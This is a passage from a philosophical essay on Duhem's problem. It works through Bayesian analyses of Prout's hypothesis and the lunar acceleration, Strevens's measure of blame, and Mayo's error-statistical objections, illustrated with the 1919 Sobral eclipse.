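- If T is false and A is true, chlorine's weight need not be near a whole number. Suppose it could equally well lie anywhere between 35 and 36. The chance that it falls in the hundredth of a unit around 35.83 is then 0.01.
- If T and A are both false, errors of measurement distort a weight that could have been anything in that range to begin with, and the probability stays at 0.01.
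- If T is true and A is false, chlorine weighs 36 and the chemists have missed it. Even a poor method tends to give a value somewhere near the truth, so a reading as close as 35.83 is more probable than it would be if T were false. This gets 0.02.

| Combination | Prior | Probability of E | Prior × probability of E | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
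| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0082 | 1 |

The chemist's credence in Prout's hypothesis falls from 0.9 to 0.878, and her credence in the measurements falls from 0.6 to 0.073. As in the lunar case, only the ratio between the last three likelihoods matters, and here it is 2:1:1. Howson and Urbach concluded that it was rational for Prout and Thomson to keep the hypothesis and correct the measurements.

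This looks very much like the lunar result, but T survives for a different reason. Newton's rivals could hardly produce the moon's acceleration unless tidal friction helped them. Prout's rivals have no such difficulty, since a chemist who doubts the whole-number rule finds 35.83 no more surprising with good measurements than with bad ones. Among the rivals, then, r is 1. If that were the whole story, T would have dropped to 0.78 and A to 0.13, as in the crucial experiment. T does better only because, once A is false, E is twice as probable on T as on its rivals. With these likelihoods the general formula shrinks to:

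new odds(T) = 2 × P(not-A) × odds(T)

For the chemist in the table this gives 2 × 0.4 × 9 = 7.2, a credence of 0.878.

Much of the argument therefore depends on the 2, which in turn depends on how large one takes the errors to be. If a faulty method is equally likely to miss by any amount up to a quarter of a unit either way, its readings spread over half a unit, and each hundredth of a unit gets 0.02. If it can miss by up to half a unit, each hundredth gets 0.01 and the advantage disappears. Boron's 6.63 is more than a third of a unit from 7, so an error of up to a quarter of a unit cannot explain it, which makes chlorine the more favourable of the two examples.

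Howson and Urbach regard their result as robust. When they lower the prior of T to 0.7, the posteriors are 0.65 for T and 0.21 for A, so a chemist should still blame the measurements. But this check varies only the prior of T, so the next table varies the prior of A as well and compares the results with those for the moon.

| Prior of T | Prior of A | Prout: new T | Prout: new A | Moon: new T | Moon: new A |
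|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

Prout's hypothesis was safe only among people who already doubted the measurements. A chemist who trusted the measurements more than the hypothesis should have given it up, although an astronomer with the same priors should still have kept the theory and blamed tidal friction.

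### Whether the hypothesis deserved 0.9

Popper would have rejected a prior of 0.9 for any universal law, because he held that the probability of such a law is always zero. According to *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, an obituary from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Howson showed in a 1973 paper that this probability need not be zero. His result permits a prior of 0.9 but gives no reason to choose it.

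Critical Rationalism objects that the prior for Prout's hypothesis (T) reflects opinion in England. Chemists on the Continent were always sceptical, and by the middle of the century the Belgian chemist Jean Servais Stas had concluded that Prout's law was an illusion. Howson and Urbach mention this but do not lower the prior. Someone who gave T only 0.2 and the assumption about the measurements (A) 0.6 would end with 0.17 for T and 0.5 for A. She would hardly change her mind about Prout and would have no strong view about the measurements.

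A Bayesian can accept all of this, since the calculation was only about chemists like Prout and Thomson. Critical Rationalism raises another objection that is harder to answer. Chemists believed that atomic weights were whole numbers because their measurements had come out close to whole numbers, and they had used much the same techniques on chlorine. If those techniques were good enough to support the hypothesis, the chlorine measurement should have counted against it.

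In Bayesian terms, the objection is that T and A are not independent. A chemist who learned that the techniques were bad would lose much of her reason for believing T, so her credence in A must be higher given T than given not-T. Suppose her credence in A given T is 0.8. The probability of E given T is then 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 instead of 0.008, and her credence in T falls to 0.78. Howson and Urbach could reply that A concerns only the samples and methods used for chlorine, which might have been faulty even if the others were not. But Prout's own remark about water applied to all gases, however well dried.

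The notes in *Elements and Atoms* suggest that the evidence was too weak to justify a probability of 0.9 in any case. Prout used one chemist's analysis of calcium, which gave nearly a whole multiple of hydrogen's weight, and passed over another's, which did not. His figures for phosphorus varied by about twice the weight of a hydrogen atom. He could neither support nor refute a rule about whole numbers with data this imprecise.

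### What isotopes showed

Chemists eventually settled the matter by improving A. Stas hoped to vindicate Prout with a long series of analyses, but in 1860 he reported that the results went against Prout's hypothesis. Scientific American's *Atomic Weights* describes slips even in his work. He dropped dry salt into silver nitrate and expected the resulting silver chloride to contain no trapped salt, and at first he did not account for silver chloride dissolving slightly in water. Still, better methods did not improve the fit with Prout's rule. As the last row of the table above shows, a believer who becomes nearly certain of A while the anomaly remains should lower her credence in T from 0.9 to 0.15.

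Some chemists kept part of the idea. Charles Marignac immediately replied to Stas that atoms might share a basic matter even if their weights were not exact multiples, because mass might not be strictly conserved when the parts combined. The historian Merz (1906) wrote that scientists had repeatedly abandoned and revived the hypothesis over the century, and he thought it hardly tenable any longer.

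A few years later physicists discovered isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* explains that chlorine, whose atomic weight is 35.45, is a mixture of isotopes. About three-quarters of its atoms weigh close to 35 and the rest close to 37. The two isotopes react almost identically, so nineteenth-century chemists could not separate them and always measured the average. Prout's rule is roughly true of single isotopes but false of the elements as chemists weighed them.

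The early measurement of chlorine's atomic weight was wrong, since 35.83 is some way from the real average. Prout and Thomson correctly blamed A, the assumptions behind the measurement, but they were mistaken in thinking that this saved T, Prout's hypothesis. Both A and T were false, a possibility to which Howson and Urbach's calculation gives a probability of less than 5 per cent.

Howson and Urbach called Prout's hypothesis "still more likely to be true than false" after the anomaly, meaning that it was probable for a chemist with the evidence of the time. Critical Rationalism objects that they should not have said this, because we now know that the hypothesis was false. But its falsity does not make their calculation a bad one, just as a dry day does not show that someone who gave a 90 per cent chance of rain reasoned badly.

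The discovery of isotopes doesn't justify Prout's confidence either. He had no evidence that chlorine was a mixture, and he attributed its measured atomic weight of 35.83 to errors of measurement. If his confidence was reasonable in 1815, that was because of what he knew then, and it would have been just as reasonable if physicists had later found no whole numbers anywhere. The objections to the 0.9 are stronger than the complaint about truth because they concern data Prout had.

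### The questions Lakatos left open

Lakatos left the hard core to a methodological decision. Howson and Urbach object that he does not explain which claims belong in it or when scientists should give them up. Mayo quotes their claim that "the questions left unanswered by Lakatos are answered with the help of Bayes's theorem".

On Howson and Urbach's account, nobody needs to decide that a claim is in the core. A claim behaves like a core claim as long as it is probable and the anomalies count more heavily against the auxiliaries. This explains why astronomers protected the law of gravitation and not the assumption about tidal friction. Lakatos's appeal to a decision does not explain that by itself. Howson and Urbach's account also makes the core relative to a person. Prout's hypothesis was a core claim for Thomson but never for a sceptic on the Continent, even if both of them measured atomic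 weights.

Bayes's theorem can also be used to work out when to stop defending a theory. Suppose a theory T starts with a probability of 0.9 and faces a series of anomalies, each involving a different auxiliary with a prior of 0.6. With the likelihoods from Prout's case, each anomaly multiplies the odds on T by 0.8, so T becomes less probable than not at the tenth. The lunar likelihoods divide the odds by only 1.03 each time, so T stays more probable than not until the 75th anomaly.

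The probabilities are very different if one auxiliary is responsible for all the anomalies. Suppose A is the assumption that chemical analysis in general is accurate. The chlorine result alone lowers the probability of A to 0.073. A second near miss of the same kind, with the same likelihoods, then raises the probability of T from 0.878 to 0.935, because the chemist already expects errors and the value is again close to a whole number. This may be how Prout's supporters could tolerate so many anomalies, but it works only for near misses. If the measured weights had been scattered evenly between the whole numbers, each one would have lowered the probability of T.

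Given her priors and likelihoods, the chemist can use Bayes's theorem to calculate how confident she should still be in the theory after ten anomalies. The theorem doesn't determine how low her confidence must be before she drops the theory.

### Is the model "essentially correct"?

Howson and Urbach argue that the match between their calculations and the way scientists actually assigned blame shows the Bayesian model to be "essentially correct". Mayo replies that being able to reconstruct an episode does not show this. If the probabilities for the theory T and the auxiliary hypothesis A were swapped, the same method would lead us to blame the theory.

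Bayes's theorem itself supports her point, because a match with history is evidence for the model only to the extent that the match would be less probable if the model were wrong. Howson and Urbach already knew that Prout had blamed the measurements when they set their two priors and three likelihoods. They could have matched almost any verdict, whether or not Prout reasoned like a Bayesian, so the match is weak evidence that he did.

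The model rules out some patterns of blame once the priors and likelihoods are fixed, so a historian could test it. She would need to learn from letters or earlier publications how far particular scientists trusted each hypothesis before the anomaly, then check whom or what they blamed. In Prout's case the believers defended the hypothesis and the sceptics did not, which fits the model but fits equally well with the idea that people defend whatever they already believe.

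The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky concluded in 1972 that man, in weighing evidence, "is not a Bayesian at all". Howson and Urbach reply, in a passage that Critical Rationalism quotes, that people make mistakes by standards they accept. They point out that most people get a simple four-card logic puzzle wrong, which is no reason to doubt logic. This is a fair defence of Bayes's theorem as a standard for good reasoning. But if people's departures from the model do not count against it, their agreement with it is at most weak evidence in its favour.

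Howson and Urbach could say that only cases of good reasoning are relevant, and that Prout and Thomson reasoned well. Not all of Prout and Thomson's contemporaries agreed. When Thomson later published a large set of measurements in support of the hypothesis, Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading analytical chemist of the day, wrote that the kindest thing other chemists could do was forget that the work had ever appeared.

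## Strevens on separating the failed prediction from other information

The calculations for the moon and for chlorine both start from priors of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, and in both the prediction from T and A fails. Yet the credence in T ends at 0.897 for the moon and 0.878 for chlorine, and it would end at 0.783 in a crucial experiment. In all three cases the scientist learns that T and A are not both true, so the differences must come from something else she learns from E. The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks a solution to Duhem's problem should set this other information aside. In *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), he argues that the usual Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem can't be solved, and he offers a different solution.

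### Newstein's testimony

Strevens imagines a brilliant scientist, Newstein, who vouches for both T and E. Since T and A together exclude E, Newstein must think that A is false. If an experiment then shows that E is true, it refutes the combination of T and A, which counts against T. But it also shows that Newstein was right about E, which is a reason to trust Newstein about T. If Newstein's testimony is strong enough evidence, T will end up more probable than before.

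Bayes's theorem gives the right credence in T here. But that credence rises because of Newstein's reputation, so the rise does not show how to divide the blame for the failed prediction. Strevens objects that the usual posterior reflects only the combined effect of the reputation and the failed prediction.

A related charge is that the Bayesian begs the question. A sceptic who thinks Duhem's problem has no solution believes that E bears on T and A only as a group. The Bayesian replies by assigning values to P(E | T) and P(E | not-T), but these already settle how E bears on T alone. Bayes's theorem then yields a posterior for T, as it would whatever the values were. Strevens starts instead from something the sceptic accepts, that T and A are not both true.

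### Credence in T after the refutation alone

Write Q(T) for the credence in T on the supposition that "T and A" is false, and nothing more. If that is all the scientist learns, T can be true only if A is false. So Q(T) is the prior probability of "T and not-A" divided by the prior probability that T and A are not both true:

Q(T) = P(T and not-A) / (1 − P(T and A))

The probability of "T and A" is P(A | T) × P(T), and the probability of "T and not-A" is (1 − P(A | T)) × P(T). Substituting these gives Strevens's measure:

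Q(T) = P(T) × (1 − P(A | T)) / (1 − P(A | T) × P(T))

For A, swap the two letters throughout.

In the lunar table, this means crossing out the top row and rescaling the other three. Their priors were 0.36 (only T true), 0.06 (only A true) and 0.04 (neither true), which add up to 0.46. So Q(T) = 0.36 / 0.46 = 0.783 and Q(A) = 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.130. The calculation uses no likelihood of E, so an astronomer can do it without deciding how probable the moon's acceleration would be under theories that nobody has invented.

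The refutation alone can never raise the probability of T. It leaves that probability unchanged only if T was already certainly true or certainly false, or if P(A | T) was zero. Otherwise T loses probability, and it loses more the larger P(A | T) is. T also keeps a larger share of its probability if it started high. When P(A | T) is 0.6, a theory that starts at 0.9 keeps 87 per cent of its probability, and one that starts at 0.3 keeps 49 per cent. When P(A | T) is 0.9, they keep 53 and 14 per cent respectively.

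On Strevens's measure, some resistance to contrary evidence is correct, because a person who was confident of T beforehand should remain more confident of it than someone who had doubts. Gershman (2019), drawing on both Dorling and Strevens, remarks that psychologists often regard such resistance as a flaw in reasoning.

The advantage of starting high depends partly on the scale, however. In odds, the measure becomes:

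odds on T after the refutation = P(not-A | T) × prior odds on T

The prior of T does not affect the multiplier. With P(A | T) at 0.6, both theories lose 60 per cent of their odds, so Dorling's warning about the probability scale applies here too.

A comparison of T with A does not depend on the scale in this way. Subtracting Q(T) from P(T), and Q(A) from P(A), gives:

fall in T = P(T and A) × P(not-T) / (1 − P(T and A))

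fall in A = P(T and A) × P(not-A) / (1 − P(T and A))

The two falls differ only in the factors P(not-T) and P(not-A), so each hypothesis loses probability in proportion to how much the scientist doubted it beforehand. With Dorling's priors, that doubt was 0.1 for T and 0.4 for A, so A falls four times as far as T (by 0.470 against 0.117). The proportionality holds whether or not T and A are independent.

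Dorling had called it a mistake to think that the more probable hypothesis generally loses less probability when a prediction fails. Strevens revives the idea as common sense, and thinks it worth proving because philosophers had come to doubt it by the mid-twentieth century. The idea is not exclusive to Bayesians. Rowbottom (2010), in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, argues that a follower of Popper can measure how well auxiliaries have stood up to tests and use this to guide practice, and that in this respect Popper's approach is as good as the Bayesian one.

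Calculating Strevens's measure still requires an opinion about A. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, distinguish a logical form of Duhem's problem from an epistemic one, in which scientists have further information that justifies more suspicion of some assumptions than of others. They think scientists solve the epistemic form every day. Q(T) is a solution to the epistemic form, because someone who knows only that T and A are not both true, and has no credence in either, cannot calculate it. A sceptic who claims only that logic does not determine whether T or A is false could therefore accept everything Strevens has derived.

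### Where the difference between 0.783 and 0.897 comes from

Dorling's formulas for a crucial experiment also gave 0.783 and 0.130. If T and A are independent, P(not-A | T) equals P(not-A), and Strevens's odds formula becomes the one Dorling derived by setting r to 1. When r is 1, E is equally probable under each of the three combinations consistent with it. E then favours none of them over the others, so the scientist learns nothing relevant from it except that T and A are not both true.

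In other cases, the rest of what she learns appears as a separate factor. If T is true, E can happen only when A is false, so P(E | T) is P(not-A | T) × P(E | T and not-A). Putting this into the odds form of Bayes's theorem gives:

new odds(T) = odds(T) × P(not-A | T) × P(E | T and not-A) / P(E | not-T)

Strevens's measure is the part before the last fraction, and the last fraction is the effect of all the other information in E about T. In the lunar case, P(E | T and not-A) is 0.05 and P(E | not-T) is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0206, so the fraction is about 2.43. The next table splits up the results for the three cases with priors of 0.9 and 0.6.

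| Case | Prior odds on T | Odds after the refutation alone | Factor from the rest of E | Final odds | Final credence in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 9 | 3.6 | 2.43 | 8.74 | 0.897 |
| Prout's hypothesis | 9 | 3.6 | 2 | 7.2 | 0.878 |
| Crucial experiment | 9 | 3.6 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.783 |

The refutation cuts the odds on Newton's theory by 60 per cent, but the further fact that the theory's rivals did not predict the acceleration either brings them back almost to where they started. The refutation also cuts the odds on A from 1.5 to 0.15, and the rest of the lunar evidence multiplies them by 0.02, which gives the 0.003 that Dorling found.

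The two parts can oppose each other much more strongly. Dorling thought that some astronomers of the period might have had a credence in A as high as 0.99. If their credence in Newton's theory, T, was 0.9, the refutation alone would lower it to 0.08, and the rivals' failure would raise it back to 0.75.

Newstein's testimony affects the credence in T through the same factor. Suppose T and A are independent and both start at 0.5. The refutation halves the odds on T, from 1 to 0.5. If Newstein's testimony makes E eight times as probable given T and not-A as given not-T, the final odds are 4, and the credence in T rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

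So Newstein's reputation and the weakness of Newton's rivals enter the calculation at the same place, but Newstein's reputation has nothing to do with why the prediction failed. An astronomer deciding whether to blame the law of gravitation does have good reason to ask whether any other law would have done better. If she sets that question aside along with Newstein's reputation, she discards what Dorling considered the main reason for blaming the auxiliary. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024) compares the two models and also favors Dorling's.

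A Bayesian who has learned E must conditionalise on all of it. The astronomer's credence in Newton's theory should therefore be 0.897; it would have been 0.783 if she had learned only that the prediction had failed. Strevens's figure matches her actual credence only when the last fraction in the formula equals 1. He restricts his treatment to such cases, in which E affects T and A only by refuting their combination. He thinks the irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, which led astronomers to Neptune, were such a case. They counted against Newton's theory only because it gave the wrong orbit when combined with the accepted list of planets.

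Strevens admits that this may look like assuming a solution to Duhem's problem in order to solve it, since one has to judge how E bears on T before one can say that E does so only through the refutation.

### Why T and A are seldom independent

Dorling assumed that T and A were independent, and thought he could define A narrowly enough to make this true in every realistic example he had looked at. Strevens's measure does not need the assumption, because it uses P(A | T) rather than P(A). Strevens also argues that the assumption is usually false.

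One argument for independence is that T and A concern different sorts of things. T may be a law of nature, for example, while A is about how many planets there are. Strevens allows that this might make them independent before any evidence comes in, though he doubts it. But it can't keep them independent afterwards. If T and A were still independent, a scientist who discovered that A was false would have no reason to change her mind about T. But scientists in the programme have usually relied on A in earlier tests of T. If A is false, those tests lose most of their value, and T loses the support it got from them.

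A single successful prediction is enough to create the connection. Suppose T and A are independent and each have a prior probability of 0.5, so each of the four combinations has a prior of 0.25. Suppose also that a result occurs that is certain if T and A are both true and has a probability of 0.1 under each of the other combinations.

| Combination | Prior | Probability of the result | Credence after the success | Credence if a later prediction fails |
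|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.25 | 1 | 0.769 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.333 |
| T false, A true | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.333 |
| T false, A false | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.333 |

The success raises the scientist's credence in T and in A from 0.5 to about 0.85 each. T and A are no longer independent, because if she now learned that A was false, her credence in T would drop back to 0.5. Her credence in A given T is 0.91, higher than her overall credence in A.

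The last column applies Strevens's measure to a later failed prediction from the same T and A. The probability of T falls to 0.33, below its starting value. Wrongly treating the two hypotheses as independent, each with probability 0.85, would give 0.46. Their shared success makes T more vulnerable because most of T's probability now depends on A also being true.

Dorling's own figures show the same thing. If Laplace's calculation had been correct, the astronomer's credence in Newton's theory would have risen to 0.996. If she had then learned that tidal friction was substantial after all, her credence would have fallen back to 0.9.

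Defining A narrowly works well when the assumption is new, such as the purity of one particular sample of chlorine. It doesn't help when a programme has used the assumption for decades, and scientists often find those assumptions the hardest to check. Strevens says that T generally loses more probability when A is more probable. Strictly, the loss depends on P(A | T), which could be low even when P(A) is high. But he argues that the same connection between the hypotheses, which comes from shared tests, is close enough that the two probabilities usually rise and fall together.

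### The exchange with Fitelson and Waterman

In 2005 the philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied that Strevens's restriction was much stronger than it appeared, and that it oversimplified Duhem's problem. They were objecting to the idealisation that E affects T exactly as much as the bare news that T and A are not both true:

P(T | E) = Q(T)

The formula with the separate factor shows that the equation holds only if E is exactly as probable on T without A as it is on not-T. For the measure to apply to A as well, E must also be exactly as probable on A without T as it is on not-A. Both conditions hold only if all three surviving combinations give E the same probability (provided none of them started with probability zero). Neither the lunar case nor Prout's meets this requirement.

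The idealisation also implies that any result that refutes "T and A" has the same effect on T. Suppose chemists had measured the weight of chlorine as 35.5 instead of 35.83. Either value refutes the combination of Prout's hypothesis and accurate measurement. With priors of 0.9 and 0.6, Q(T) is 0.783 for both, because it does not depend on the actual reading. But suppose, as before, that a faulty method is equally likely to miss by any amount up to a quarter of a unit. Then 35.83 is close enough to 36 to be a measurement error, and the credence in Prout's hypothesis stays at 0.878. A reading of 35.5 is too far from any whole number, so the credence drops to zero.

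Strevens replied later the same year, defending his treatment of some probabilities as negligible. Whether a probability can legitimately be neglected depends on what it is small compared with. In the lunar case, P(E | not-T) is the sum of 0.0006, from rivals that explain the acceleration without tidal friction, and 0.02, from rivals combined with a substantial effect on the Earth's rotation. Dropping the 0.0006 changes the final credence in Newton's theory only from 0.897 to 0.9, so it can safely be neglected.

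P(E | T and not-A) is 0.05 and P(E | not-T) is 0.0206. The difference is only about 0.03, but Bayes's theorem depends on the ratio, which is 2.43. A more precise E would shrink both probabilities and leave the ratio unchanged. A defence of the idealisation therefore has to show that the ratio is close to 1, not just that both probabilities are tiny.

In their rejoinder of 2007, Fitelson and Waterman described the reply as useful but said that it did not deal with their most important worries, and they put a revised challenge to Strevens. They framed the problem as a comparative one. Seen that way, much of what Strevens wanted does not require his idealisation. After E, T is more probable than A if and only if:

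P(T and not-A) × P(E | T and not-A) > P(A and not-T) × P(E | A and not-T)

The combination in which both hypotheses are false cancels because it counts equally against each. If T was initially more probable than A, the first term on the left is larger than the first term on the right. T then remains more probable than A as long as E is at least as probable on T without A as it is on A without T. A scientist can often be confident of this inequality when she could not defend an exact equality. Newton's theory easily satisfies it, with 0.05 against 0.001, and so does Prout's hypothesis, with 0.02 against 0.01.

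The inequality shows which hypothesis is more probable after the failed prediction, but not how much the probability of either has dropped. To work that out, the astronomer needs the likelihoods that Strevens's measure leaves out, including the likelihood for the catch-all. Without them, she can tell that Newton's theory is still more probable than the assumption about tidal friction, but not whether her credence in the theory should be closer to 0.78 or 0.90.

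## Mayo's objection and the source of the probabilities

Strevens and his critics disagreed about which probabilities an astronomer needs to divide the blame for a failed prediction. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks that nobody's degrees of belief can settle how to divide it. She accepts Bayes's theorem and Dorling's arithmetic, but objects that Dorling had to supply the probabilities himself and that his conclusion is only as reliable as those probabilities.

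### Running the calculation in reverse

Mayo first describes the lunar case without numbers. There was a great deal of evidence for Newton's theory (T), and hardly more evidence for negligible tidal friction (A) than against it. Nobody had a plausible explanation of the moon's acceleration (E) unless A was false. Anyone, Bayesian or not, would suspect A in this situation. Dorling's version, she says, only adds "the astronomer believes that" to the front of each statement. This explains why the astronomer blames A, but it gives no reason to think the astronomer's beliefs were well founded.

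Mayo's point that swapping the probabilities of T and A would shift the blame to T also holds for the moon example, provided that the likelihoods are swapped as well as the priors. Suppose an astronomer gives A a prior of 0.9 and T a prior of 0.6. She gives E a probability of 0.05 whenever T is false, and 0.001 if T is true and A is false, because she thinks rivals to Newton's theory are fifty times as likely as tidal friction to produce the observed figure. Updating by the same rules of probability as Dorling's astronomer, she lowers her credence in T to 0.003 but her credence in A only to 0.897.

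A Bayesian could reply that these likelihoods are absurd, given the equations of the serious rivals to Newton's theory. But the implications of those equations would be just as good a reason to blame A even if nobody expressed them as a credence. Mayo agrees that scientists need background knowledge to assign blame, but denies that it should enter as subjective degrees of belief. She adds that Duhem had already made the Bayesians' point in plain words when he wrote that a physicist who blames one hypothesis is relying on his confidence in all the others.

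### What a credence of 0.003 asserts

After the anomaly, Dorling's astronomer is almost certain that tidal friction affects the moon's apparent motion, although nobody had measured it. Mayo objects that a low credence in A does not distinguish positive evidence that A is false from too little evidence to rule out a fault in A. In her view, the acceleration alone showed at best that astronomers could not rule out such a fault. They had never tested A severely, which is enough to explain why they did not reject Newton's theory. They needed further evidence about the tides to say that tidal friction was responsible.

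Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, goes further and calls Dorling's way of blaming A very unreliable, because it makes A too easy to blame when A is true. On Dorling's own figures, this is wrong, because the probability of E if A is true is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. An astronomer who blames A whenever she observes E will therefore hardly ever blame it when it is true.

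But that figure averages over the rivals to Newton's theory, weighting each by how probable the astronomer thinks it is. Suppose A is true and the correct theory of gravity, which nobody has invented, yields the observed acceleration without the tides. The astronomer will then certainly observe E and wrongly blame A. Mayo refuses to average over such possibilities because she thinks a scientific theory is either true or false, with no probability in between. The reliability of Dorling's inference therefore depends on whether one may assign probabilities to theories nobody has thought of.

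### Severe tests

Mayo calls her approach error statistics. It uses probability to describe how often a testing procedure would go wrong, never how strongly someone should believe a hypothesis. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and would very probably have agreed less well if the hypothesis were false. Scientists may blame A for a failed prediction only after the claim that A is false has passed its own severe test, regardless of their opinion of T.

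Mayo gives the example of a study comparing lung cancer rates in people exposed to a substance and people who were not. Suppose the exposed group has more cases, and a difference that large would arise by chance only 1 per cent of the time if the substance were harmless. Then the hypothesis that the substance is dangerous has passed a severe test.

Now suppose the two groups turn out alike. A researcher who still believes in the danger might search the records for something that protected the exposed group, such as vitamins, or for another illness that is more common in that group. If he tries 20 illnesses, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a misleading difference, he has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one such difference even if the substance is harmless. The difference he reports fits his hypothesis as well as the first one did, but the test was much weaker. Mayo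 argues that an account concerned only with how well hypotheses fit the data cannot reflect how strong the test was, so Bayesians have to look for the difference between the two cases in the priors.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose from symptoms, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine every wheel. Mayo accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. A doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other cause of a sore throat, let alone deciding how probable each one is. She thinks scientists can often test an auxiliary hypothesis in the same way, without involving the core theory.

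### The mirror at Sobral

Mayo's main example is the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, which Dorling also used. The larger telescope at Sobral gave Newton's value for the bending of starlight, an anomaly for Einstein's theory. Here T is Einstein's theory and A is the assumption that the telescope's mirror had kept its shape. Dorling said the astronomers had no direct evidence at the time that the mirror had distorted. But Mayo quotes notes they made at 3 a.m. on 30 May, after developing four of the plates. They had found a serious change of focus, and they wrote that only uneven expansion of the mirror in the sun's heat could have caused it.

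The astronomers compared photographs of stars near the eclipsed sun with photographs of the same stars at night, looking for small shifts in position. A change of focus also shifts the stars, because it alters the scale of the photograph. According to Mayo, even a slight change produces shifts as large as those Einstein predicted. The standard statistical method for estimating the deflection required the astronomers to know the change of focus to within 0.03 mm, and they did not know it that precisely for these plates.

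Nobody had to believe in Einstein's theory to accept this argument. Arthur Eddington, who put it forward, did believe in the theory, but that only made Newton's supporters more suspicious of him. Mayo says these supporters had every motive to attack the argument, since it removed a result that favoured Newton, but could find no grounds to attack it.

The notes date from long before anyone measured the shifts, so the astronomers did not invent the fault to discard an unwelcome number. Its cause is less certain. In *The Knowledge Machine*, Strevens describes the uneven heating as a conjecture by Eddington and his collaborators to explain why the plates were blurred. An unknown change of focus is a good reason to disregard the plates, but it does not show that a distorted mirror moved the star images from Einstein's positions to Newton's. By Mayo's own distinction, the astronomers had strong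 grounds for denying that these plates refuted Einstein, but weaker grounds for saying that the mirror had produced the Newtonian value.

The eclipse results that agreed with Einstein's prediction were an anomaly for Newton's theory, and for about three years Newton's supporters suggested other causes for the deflection. One of them, Anderson, proposed that air cooled by the moon's shadow had acted as a lens. His critics answered that this would have required a large drop in temperature, which nobody had observed, and that the effect would have been far too small under any reasonable assumptions.

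The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge had a personal reason for defending Newton. He was a spiritualist who believed he could communicate with his dead son Raymond through the ether, an invisible medium filling space, and he thought Einstein's theory threatened it. Mayo argues that Lodge's credences could well have met Dorling's conditions. A Bayesian would then have to call him rational for being almost certain that something other than gravity had bent the light. But she says even the firmest Newtonians looked for separate evidence of another cause, rather than treating the deflection itself as strong evidence for one.

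We can use Dorling's formula to work out what Lodge would have had to believe. Let T be Newton's theory and A the assumption that only gravity bent the light. Suppose that an unknown disturbance had a 1/20 chance of producing the observed value, as in the lunar case, and that Einstein's theory made that value practically certain. If Lodge gave Einstein's theory half of the credence he set aside for rivals to Newton, r is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. With priors of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, his credence in Newton's theory falls to 0.36. To bring r down to the lunar value of 0.02, he would have had to give Einstein's theory no more than a thousandth of the credence he set aside for rivals. A Bayesian can identify this as the strange opinion in Lodge's system, but she cannot call it irrational as long as it is consistent with his other opinions.

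### What consistency can justify

Dorling accepted this consequence from the start. In a passage Mayo quotes from the 1979 paper, he says that for the Bayesian, rationality "simply means conformity" with Bayes's theorem. On this view, known as personalism, a scientist's priors are up to her, and the theorem determines only how to revise them consistently.

Howson (1997), in *A Logic of Induction*, defends personalism by comparing probability with deductive logic. We can use logic to work out what follows from our premises but not whether they are true, and nobody thinks it useless for that reason. He distinguishes two complaints about the priors in historical examples. The first is that they are historically inaccurate, and he replies that they are an attempt to represent what the people involved actually believed. The second is that the theory does not specify which priors people ought to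 have. Howson admits this, and doubts that any sound theory could do so, because observations never determine a unique theory. He accepts that someone could consistently doubt that a bomb brought down Pan Am flight 103, despite overwhelming evidence. He thinks a person who reasons soundly from bizarre premises is more likely to be called "mad" than "irrational".

Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, answers that if Howson told her his credence in a hypothesis, she would want to know whether it was warranted, and that its consistency with his other credences would be of little use to her. The comparison with logic supports her, because a valid argument from a doubtful premise gives us no reason to accept its conclusion. Likewise, Dorling's calculation shows that an astronomer with certain opinions should blame tidal friction, but it doesn't show whether the astronomer should hold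 those opinions. Howson would not deny this, but he and Mayo disagree about whether anything better is available.

According to Mayo, the philosopher John Earman, who describes himself as a fallen Bayesian, agrees with her that the Bayesian calculation does not solve Duhem's problem. He still calls it a "highly qualified success for Bayesianism", because he finds it an illuminating way to represent the problem. Mayo disputes even that, since she finds Duhem's own statement clear enough. Earman's view is more convincing. Dorling's formulas imply that an astronomer may have to blame an assumption she trusts more than the theory, and that the precision of a failed prediction may make no difference. Neither result is obvious, and nobody could learn either from Duhem's statement.

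The formulas also help answer the charge that Dorling picked numbers to suit his conclusion. In the lunar case, as long as r is small, most of the other numbers, including the prior of 0.9, can change a great deal without changing the conclusion.

Bayesians sometimes add that people with different priors will come to agree as evidence accumulates. Mathematicians have proved theorems to this effect, but Howson warns against relying on them. They concern what happens in the limit and do not establish how close two people's probabilities will be after any finite number of observations.

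### Howson's counterexample

Howson also attacks severe testing directly. Suppose that 999 people in every 1,000 have a certain disease. A test for it always comes out negative for healthy people, but it comes out negative for 5 per cent of ill people too. A woman picked at random tests negative. The result fits the hypothesis that she is healthy and would have been improbable if she were ill, so the hypothesis appears to have passed a severe test. But if 1,000 people take the test, about 50 who are ill and only one who is healthy will test negative, so the chance that she is healthy is under 2 per cent.

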